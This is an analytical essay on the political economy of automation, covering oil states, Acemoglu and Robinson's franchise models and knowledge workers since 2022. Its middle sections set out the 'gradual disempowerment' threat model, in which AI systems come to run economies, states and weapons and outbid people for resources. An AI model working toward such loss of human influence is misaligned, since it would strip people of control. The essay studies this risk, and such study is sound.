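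Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in 2014 and found that oil made a move to democracy less likely only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil, but governments then took control of the industry. This is a good reason to accept a limited version of the theory, in which oil helps existing autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

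Norway is the standard exception. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before the country found a large oilfield in 1969. Parliament later put the state's oil income into a public fund and limited how much governments could spend from it. Norwegian voters did not lose power when the oil money arrived, but most adults still work and pay heavy taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large income from resources while it still needs its people's work and taxes.

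Some papers on AI exaggerate how badly oil states treat their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries, with average incomes of roughly 30,000 and 20,000 dollars a year. The Guardian did report in 2013 that between two and four million Saudis lived on less than about 17 dollars a day. That is hardship in an expensive country, but these people were a minority, and their incomes were far above the usual lines for extreme poverty.

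The claim fits Venezuela in recent years. According to a 2021 survey by Venezuelan universities, about three quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty. But Venezuela also had both oil and competitive elections for four decades after 1958, so oil alone cannot explain what happened there.

The Gulf states are a better example of people who receive an income without much say in government. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and it has never had an elected national legislature. Citizens are still far better off than the foreign workers who do much of the labour. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of residents and almost the whole private workforce, yet they cannot vote and risk deportation if they organise. Tilly noted that employers often prefer foreign workers for this reason. These workers are more economically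 useful than the citizens they serve but do not have more power, so usefulness alone does not bring power.

### Votes as protection against revolt

In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an explanation for why elites gave the poor the vote that does not depend on the poor being economically useful. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* describes a country where a rich elite rules and a poor majority can occasionally revolt, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war. The elite can try to prevent a revolt by handing out money, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If they expect another chance to revolt soon, they may accept the money. Otherwise, they will revolt now unless the elite offers something lasting. The vote is lasting because it lets the poor set taxes even when they are unable to revolt.

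In a simplified version of the model, the elite can prevent a revolt with occasional payments, and keep the vote to itself, only if:

T × (1 − β + βq) ≥ R

T is the most the elite can pay in a dangerous year, and q is the chance that any later year will be dangerous. β is the weight people give to next year compared with this one, and R is what the poor would have each year after a revolution.

Suppose that T is 10, β is 0.9 and R is 5. If one year in ten is dangerous, the left side is 10 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 1.9. This is less than R, so payments are not enough, and the elite has to extend the vote or face a revolt. If six years in ten are dangerous, the left side is 6.4, which is more than R, and the elite can keep paying instead. The elite can therefore meet a constant threat with money alone, but has to grant a permanent right to vote to prevent a revolt when the threat is rare.

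Acemoglu and Robinson argue that imperial Germany built a welfare state before it became a full democracy because its socialist movement was large and well organised. Saudi Arabia's response to the Arab uprisings of 2011 looks similar. The king promised about 130 billion dollars for wages, housing and other benefits, but no national elections.

Aidt and Jensen's finding about revolutions in neighbouring countries supports the model, as does the evidence that the riots of 1830 helped reformers at the next British election. But the model does not explain every reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then spend more on things that benefited everyone, such as clean water and sewers, and less on favours for a few.

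### When rulers block new technology

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) also asked who can stop a new technology. They argued that the most effective opponents are people who have political power and expect to lose it because of the technology. Economists had usually pointed to people who stood to lose income, but the paper argued that these people can do little unless they hold political power. People who are sure of keeping power, in turn, have no reason to object, because they can tax the new wealth.

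Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, turned this into a model of a ruler's choice. Its logic appears in a simple comparison, where the ruler blocks the technology if:

chance of staying in power without it × revenue without it > chance of staying in power with it × revenue with it

In the invented figures below, the technology raises revenue from 100 to 130:

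| Ruler's position | Chance of staying, without and with the technology | Expected revenue, without and with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100% and 95% | 100 and 123.5 | Allow |
| Faces strong rivals either way | 50% and 50% | 50 and 65 | Allow |
| Safe only if nothing changes | 90% and 50% | 90 and 65 | Block |

Rulers are more likely to block a new technology when holding office is worth more to them. For example, staying in power might be worth 100 to a ruler without the technology and 130 with it, while the technology would cut his chance of staying from 90 to 75 per cent. He allows it, because his expected payoff rises from 90 to 97.5. If holding office is worth another 100 in either case, he blocks it, because his expected payoff would fall from 180 to 172.5. A foreign threat can make rulers less likely to block technology, since a backward country may lose a war and its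 ruler may lose everything.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while landed aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked development. This is more an interpretation of a few countries than a test, because nobody measured beforehand how secure each ruler felt. Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complains that Acemoglu's models seem to predict conflicting outcomes, with elites compensating losers in some and facing revolution in others. The models specify when each outcome should occur, but historians who already know what happened can easily choose the model that fits.

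The model implies that governments are unlikely to stop AI automation to protect workers. Governments have reason to welcome automation both when they are confident of staying in office and when they fear foreign rivals.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Several years before the phrase "gradual disempowerment" became common, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022), a paper on AI, that people who are indispensable to production keep bargaining power in politics as well as at work. Much useful knowledge exists only in people's heads, so nobody can buy it outright or gather it in one place. Once it is in a machine, a company can do both. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but the recipients would be in a weak position if those in control decided to stop.

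Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning in January 2025 to the economy, the state and culture. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures respond to what people do, and at present they mostly produce outcomes that people want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
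3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some incentives already reward harmful outcomes, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Each system affects the others, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses elsewhere.
6. If the losses grow together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might eventually be unable to secure their own survival.

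People have implicit influence over a government that needs their work or cooperation, though this is easy to overlook. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools whether or not anyone votes for them. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that the troops may refuse. If AI did most of the work, supplied most of the tax revenue and ran the weapons, this influence would weaken even if no one changed the constitution. Laws that AI wrote and interpreted might also become too complicated for people to use without its help.

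People who lose economic power can lose political power too, even when they try to prevent it. Suppose AI drives down wages, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the government for their living, and the government would get less of its revenue from them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. No one has to plan any of this, because firms and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to competitors that do not.

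Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, the second worse than the first. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over a much larger economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Wages would not necessarily fall early enough to warn people. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

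The argument depends heavily on how much implicit influence adds to votes and laws, which is hard to measure because no society has lacked such influence. The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Oil has mainly helped autocrats keep power that voters never had, which is different from taking power away from voters. Kulveit and colleagues also treat public education as a response to the state's need for its citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, but her study found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflict to teach obedience. A state with automated police might care less about whether its citizens are obedient, but wanting their obedience is different from needing their skills.

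### The intelligence curse and competition between states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the theory of oil states to AI. In their scenario, companies first stop hiring junior staff and then automate more senior jobs. As income comes to depend on owning AI rather than employing people, companies and governments lose their financial reasons to invest in people. Drago and Laine want to prevent AI disasters without concentrating control over the technology, give ordinary people AI tools that make their work more valuable, and strengthen democratic institutions before the need for human work declines.

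In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that democracy spread because states that educated their people and gave them freedom had stronger economies and armies, not because rulers became morally enlightened. He said that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". On this view, if AI can do the producing and the fighting, competition between states will no longer favour free societies and might even put them at a disadvantage.

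Duvenaud expects unemployed people to become more politically active, which could make governments less tolerant. A country can put up with roadblocks and demonstrations when most people have to be at work. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, he thinks the government would restrict protest to survive. The government would also have less reason to let people move and organise freely. People who lived on a fixed public budget might support restrictions on one another, because a larger payment to one group would mean less for the rest.

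This seems to contradict Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which unrest brings people the vote, but the outcome depends on how likely a revolt is to succeed. If automated surveillance and policing reduced R in the earlier example from 5 to 1.5, occasional payments worth 1.9 would be enough to prevent a revolt, even with only one dangerous year in ten. The elite would no longer have a reason to offer the vote. People who already have the vote are in a better position than people demanding it, because someone would have to take it away.

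Two more formal papers deal with parts of the argument. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people, counting AI as a kind of labour:

human share = human wage × human work ÷ (human wage × human work + AI wage × AI work)

Stiefenhofer assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. With a decay rate of 3, and equal values for the initial human wage and the highest AI wage, people receive only about 22 per cent of labour income when AI does half the work. This steep fall follows from the assumption about wages. In the production function he starts from, the wage rises as human work becomes scarcer, so he is wrong to derive a wage of zero from it. The model also leaves out politics, and people's share of votes need not fall with their share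 of labour income.

Irwin and colleagues use a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax ÷ national income = (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, a rise in capital's share from 40 to 90 per cent reduces the maximum from about 46 to about 10 per cent of national income. Irwin and colleagues propose replacing the lost revenue with a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. The tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it would not make the government need its people's work again. Because it would apply only to final purchases, the government might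 still have some interest in customers having money to spend.

### Objections and replies

Many people expect property rights and elections to survive even if human work loses its value. Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that if people own the AI systems, the profits will go to people. Duvenaud answered that these owners would be like a figurehead king, formally owning an economy they neither run nor understand. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against the possibility that people keep a small share of the income forever.

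But secure property would do little for people who own nothing. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, points out that once machines do all the inventing, a government can redistribute the income they generate without discouraging invention, because it no longer takes human effort. But he expects the owners to resist, and notes that even without robots, Soviet leaders ruled for decades after losing their people's cooperation.

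People can keep political power when their government needs them less. Young men kept the vote when armies stopped needing them, and Norwegians kept control of their government when it became rich from oil. But those in control can also remove voting rights quickly, even from people whose work they need. Being useful brings power only to people who are free to withhold their work, and Black workers in Louisiana were not. The state's farms depended on them, yet the number of Black registered voters fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Officials and armed white supremacists could keep them from voting, and landowners could still make them work.

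Pensioners are a familiar example of people who have political power but no longer work. In the 2020 American election, 76 per cent of people aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011 British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 per cent. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the American public pension, made older people more active in politics because it gave them a benefit to protect and the resources to protect it.

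Pensioners show that people without jobs can use their votes effectively, but they have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. They paid contributions for decades, which gives them a moral claim, and younger voters support pensions because they expect to draw one. Above all, other people's work still pays for their pensions.

AI might also help people defend their interests. An AI that faithfully served its user could read proposed laws, organise campaigns and negotiate with officials, all of which now take money or time. Duvenaud agrees that AI advisers could improve representation at first. But companies and governments would have such advisers too, and probably better ones. The terms an adviser could negotiate would also still depend on what its user could withhold from the other side. Kulveit and colleagues add that even if each AI followed its instructions, competition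 could still push the economy in a direction nobody had chosen.

Francois thinks people will remain necessary for a different reason. Even perfect machines need goals, and people change their minds about what they want. A society might tell its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, then decide by 2050 that animals matter as well. People would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to other citizens and agree on new instructions. Francois argues that this work could employ many people. He also says that societies where everyone has a voice would have the most of it. A small ruling group would need far fewer people to help it decide what it wanted, so the work depends on the political power it is supposed to preserve.

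If the economy grows enough, people could earn more even as their share of income falls. If their share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent while the economy grew a hundredfold, their total income would still rise by two thirds. They could buy more manufactured goods and more of most services, but AI companies would compete with them for land and energy. If the price of land rose in line with the economy, people's total income would buy only a sixtieth as much land as before. Duvenaud imagines a family that lives in luxury on an acre while others ask why so much space and power should support so few minds. Political influence is probably like land, since it depends on how much a group can spend compared with its rivals.

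### Losing one trade and losing nearly all work

Earlier groups whose skill lost its value lived among people whose work others still needed, so they or their children could enter other trades. They could also find allies who still had bargaining power, such as the building workers who helped stonecutters keep up their wages. They benefited, too, from rights that covered everyone. A law that gives all adults the vote still covers people in an obsolete trade, and a police force that must respect most of the population will usually treat them with some restraint as well.

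Other workers' taxes could also pay to support displaced workers. If 5 per cent of workers lose their jobs, 19 remain to support each one, but if 95 per cent do, each remaining worker would have to support 19 people. The money would then have to come from the owners of the machines or from the state, and neither would need much from the people it supported. Displaced workers who kept their votes are weak evidence that a whole population could do the same, because their governments still depended on most of the people who voted.

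The loss of nearly all work would also give a majority of people a common grievance. Handloom weavers and telephone operators were too few to win a national election, but people who had lost work to AI might win one easily. Soldiers and police would have relatives among them, at least until machines replaced the soldiers and police too. In February 1917, the Russian monarchy fell within days of troops in Petrograd joining the crowds they had orders to suppress.

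How much that majority could achieve would depend on how quickly AI replaced workers. If it replaced most of them within a few years, they could vote together while elections still worked and the government still needed people to enforce its orders. If it replaced one occupation at a time, people who still had jobs might see little reason to help those who had lost theirs, just as telephone operators in one city had little reason to protest when another city changed to dial. By the time most voters had lost their jobs, they might have much less bargaining power.

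## Knowledge workers since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has become a cheap substitute for skills that people spent years learning at university or on the job. Translators, illustrators, screenwriters and mathematicians generally have more education than the handloom weavers had, and can more easily get newspapers to report their complaints. But they have faced this competition for only four years, and most people around them still have work.

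### What the economic figures show

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. The rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government revised its job figures for September and October down by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Nobody can confidently trace these totals to AI. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, and one economist quoted by Rainey took the report as a sign of full employment.

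Layoffs offer a more direct link, because some employers name AI as the reason. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised or didn't refill when someone left. It may also include cuts that companies wanted to make anyway but blamed on AI to please investors. Another firm's count fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable of office work during those months, so the drop probably reflects a change in what companies chose to announce.

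Goldman estimated from its modelling that the industries AI affects most had a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June. It sees the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Hiring of young people seems to have suffered more than the jobs of existing staff. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most affected occupations was about 19 per cent lower than expected. Technology firms also hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

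Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11 and expects companies to delay most of the layoffs until a recession, as they did with earlier automation (Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026)).

The labour share has also fallen. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported that December, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share was close to 58 per cent around 1970, and most of the decline came before ChatGPT. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing anyone. If employees receive 52 dollars of every 100, and the economy then grows by 5 dollars that all go to chipmakers' shareholders, the employees' share drops to 49.5 per cent although their pay hasn't changed. The measure also leaves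 out the self-employed, so it misses most freelance translators and illustrators.

### Translators and illustrators

Customers can stop sending work to a freelancer without announcing a layoff. In a January 2024 survey of members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of the translators and 26 per cent of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to AI. Fewer than 800 members replied, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply.

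Studies of pay and hiring find effects in the same direction, but smaller. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, an online job market. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the writing trades it affected won about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. A good record on the site did not protect them. Translators were affected earlier. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023 without Google Translate.

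Many agencies now pay translators to correct machine translations. They still need to know both languages, but an agency can compare their fees with those of anyone able to tidy up the draft, which makes translators cheaper to replace.

Freelancers can do little about this by bargaining. Illustrators who agreed with each other on a minimum price could break American competition law, much as weavers who joined together to raise wages broke the Combination Acts. Illustrators have gone to court instead, because copyright gives them property rights in their past work, which the weavers never had.

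So far, lawsuits have won compensation for copying but not for lost work. Three illustrators sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators in January 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims proceed in August 2024. Book authors got further when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book, for downloading pirated copies. The judge in that case had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so a company that pays for its books may still be free to build a cheap substitute for their authors. Translators of instruction manuals have even less to claim because they usually sign the copyright over to the client.

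### Hollywood writers

Screenwriters had a union that could stop production, the Writers Guild of America. About 11,500 of its members were on strike from May to September 2023, and AI was among the main issues. The contract that ended the strike restricts AI but does not ban it. Under the contract, AI cannot count as a writer, and companies cannot make writers use it and must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material.

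Under the contract's most valuable clause, an AI draft does not count as a script. This matters because studios pay less for rewriting an existing script than for writing a new one. Suppose a new script costs 100,000 dollars and a rewrite 40,000 (invented figures). If an AI draft counted as a script, a studio could generate one and pay a writer 40,000 to rewrite it. Under the clause, the studio still owes the writer 100,000. The union thus kept up its members' rates without keeping out AI, as American printers did with the Linotype.

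Copyright law supports this arrangement. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, so a studio could not stop others from copying a script that no person had written.

But the 2023 terms could not make studios produce more shows. The guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 per cent fewer than the season before. The strike and cutbacks at streaming services explain that fall better than AI does.

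Job losses then shaped the next negotiation. In April 2026 the two sides agreed on a new contract after less than a month of talks, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). The union's health fund was running short, partly because fewer writers had jobs, according to the WGA's summary. The contract should bring the fund at least 321 million dollars, including 280 million in new money from the companies. Screen Daily reports that minimum pay will rise by 10.5 per cent over the four-year term, or about 2.5 per cent a year, when US prices were rising by 3.7 per cent.

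Screen Daily describes the new contract as preserving the AI protections of 2023, while TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the guild's negotiators called them expanded. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). About 8,500 had voted in 2023, nearly all in favour. The lower turnout may mean only that members were less interested in a deal reached without a strike.

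The contract runs until May 2030, a long time at the current speed of AI progress, and binds only the companies that signed it. If small firms outside Hollywood learn to make popular films with AI and few writers, the guild will be like the Chicago stonecutters, who stopped the machines in their own city and saw the work move to the quarries.

### Mathematicians

Research mathematicians seemed to have one of the hardest skills to replace. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that by October AI could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour.

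On 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the best-known open problems, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that a solution is only a means to understanding. In their view, companies that use famous problems to test their products produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, often without crediting the people whose ideas the answers rest on. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

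Few displaced groups have received so much attention. Le Monde published the declaration in French the same day, and Howlett covered it for Scientific American in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. But the medallists had nothing to withhold, since AI companies do not need their permission to work on a problem. The declaration contains no threat and no specific demand. On 6 October, less than four weeks later, OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

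Some mathematicians disagreed with the medallists. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before and will change again. András Juhász of Oxford admitted that he feared for his own job, but complained in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research. Filippo de Strata's attack on printing similarly mixed concern for the scribes' livelihood with a learned man's dislike of cheap books.

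The medallists have little reason to fear for their jobs, but early-career mathematicians have more. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey by three MIT mathematicians of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts) at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said that they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread through mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to reply, and Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating it as rigorous. On the other hand, almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's release of 6 October.

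To illustrate replacement cost, one respondent said a university could give a professor 2,000 dollars' worth of AI use or pay a postdoc 40,000 dollars a year, and did not trust administrators to choose well. Another thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because somebody has to keep up with what AI produces. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a more optimistic mood that summer, based on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from professors to new graduate students. Many expected AI to help their own work, at least in the near future.

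The dispute about authorship is also partly about jobs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, holds that results belong to specific authors who take the credit and answer for mistakes. AI companies disagree about this even among themselves. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Hiring committees use a young mathematician's papers as evidence of talent, but papers no longer show who is talented if anyone with an AI subscription can produce a good theorem.

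Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to give up this "ownership culture" and hire people based on their talks, discussions and teaching. That would preserve a kind of status for mathematicians, but it would not give universities a reason to pay for as many of them. Professors with permanent posts have something like the New York printers' jobs for life. As with the printers, the loss falls mainly on people who have not yet been hired into one.

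### Employees of AI companies

The people who build AI are among those who have gained most from it. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) explains that they did not just ask their employers to slow down because each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to do so alone.

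The letter's signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, so it was not a demand by workers against management. They asked for nothing about pay or jobs, and nobody threatened to stop work. The letter is therefore better evidence that employees could express their views than that they had bargaining power.

Tech employees had won some earlier disputes with their employers. In 2018 Google let a military contract lapse after about 4,000 employees protested and some resigned. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, OpenAI badly needed its staff, who had somewhere else to go. But in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests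 over a contract with the Israeli government. Google could easily replace a few dozen protesters, whereas OpenAI could hardly have replaced nearly all its staff.

That leverage depends on the skill that the companies are trying to automate. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, a threat by 700 researchers to leave would put much less pressure on their employer than it did in 2023. The remaining staff might still be powerful, as dockworkers are, if a company could not run its automated research without their supervision. They would lose that power too if AI took over the supervision.

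AI researchers can foresee their skills losing value, and they have an unusual amount of money. Many own shares in their employers, which should keep their value even if AI replaces the researchers. They also have one legal protection of their own, a 2025 California law that forbids large AI developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks. But employees who no longer do the research will have less inside knowledge to report.

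### Votes, laws and data centres

Studies of industrial robots found some effects on voting, but the evidence on AI so far is mostly about opinions. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Such fears do not necessarily lead people to demand new policies. In an experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the earliest date did little to change their support for retraining or a guaranteed income.

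Fear of AI may make people less politically active. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed a survey of more than 37,000 people across Europe. Those who thought that AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in politics. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people who read that AI would replace workers also became less trusting of democracy, which suggests that the survey result does not just reflect dissatisfied people taking a gloomier view of everything. The lower participation in the survey resembles the lower turnout that Chugunova and colleagues found where robots had spread.

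In November 2026, American voters opposed the development of data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Cameron reports these results in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and pollution, and Cameron describes data centres as a stand-in for wider worries about the cost of living. It would therefore be a mistake to count these as votes by displaced workers. Job fears add to the general hostility to AI, but the results cannot show how much.

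The votes show that AI companies still need ordinary people's permission to build near them, not only their work. A small town can refuse permission whether or not its residents have useful skills. This power is limited because a company can try the next town. Some workers also want the construction to go ahead, since Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the usual trend would predict.

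Legislatures have mostly responded with narrow rules about consent and information. A 2024 California law protects performers from vague contracts that let a studio replace them with a digital copy. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a law that would make employers report layoffs caused by AI but would not compensate the workers. In Britain, Elton John and Paul McCartney joined a campaign to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they use. The House of Lords voted for the idea several times in 2025, but the government used its majority in the Commons to pass its bill without it. None of these measures resembles the price supports that American farmers won, or even the cooperatives and reserved products that India's handloom weavers got.

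### Licences, unions and the way out

Licensing protects some professions more strongly than fame does. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy and left treatment to licensed professionals. Doctors and lawyers benefit from similar rules about who may practise. In the wage formula, a licence works like the list of textiles reserved for Indian handlooms, because it keeps customers from using the cheaper substitute. But it does not stop one licensed professional from using AI to do the work of three. Translators, illustrators and programmers mostly need no licence, so customers can legally replace them with AI.

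Knowledge workers are also more likely to vote than people with less schooling, and many have savings that let them hold out or retrain, but most lack an organisation. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the screenwriters' guild is an exception even among creative workers. Knowledge work also rarely has to happen in a particular place. Dockworkers can close a port, but if local illustrators refuse a job, the customer can send it abroad or give it to a machine the same afternoon.

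Individual incentives make it harder still to act together. Among the young mathematicians who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 per cent paid at least part of it themselves. Each of them can get more done with AI, and someone who refuses to use it may lose a job to someone who does. But as they produce more with AI, universities need to hire fewer of them.

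Moving to another occupation may be the hardest part for knowledge workers. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could become typists, because dial exchanges didn't affect typing jobs. A graphic designer who considers marketing or customer service will find AI there too. Goldman's economists found that people who lost jobs that AI can affect take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that workers of 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, 2026). This delay is modest, and it comes at a time of low unemployment. If AI spreads through many occupations at once, as the argument for gradual disempowerment assumes, even people with savings and a degree will have fewer occupations to move into.
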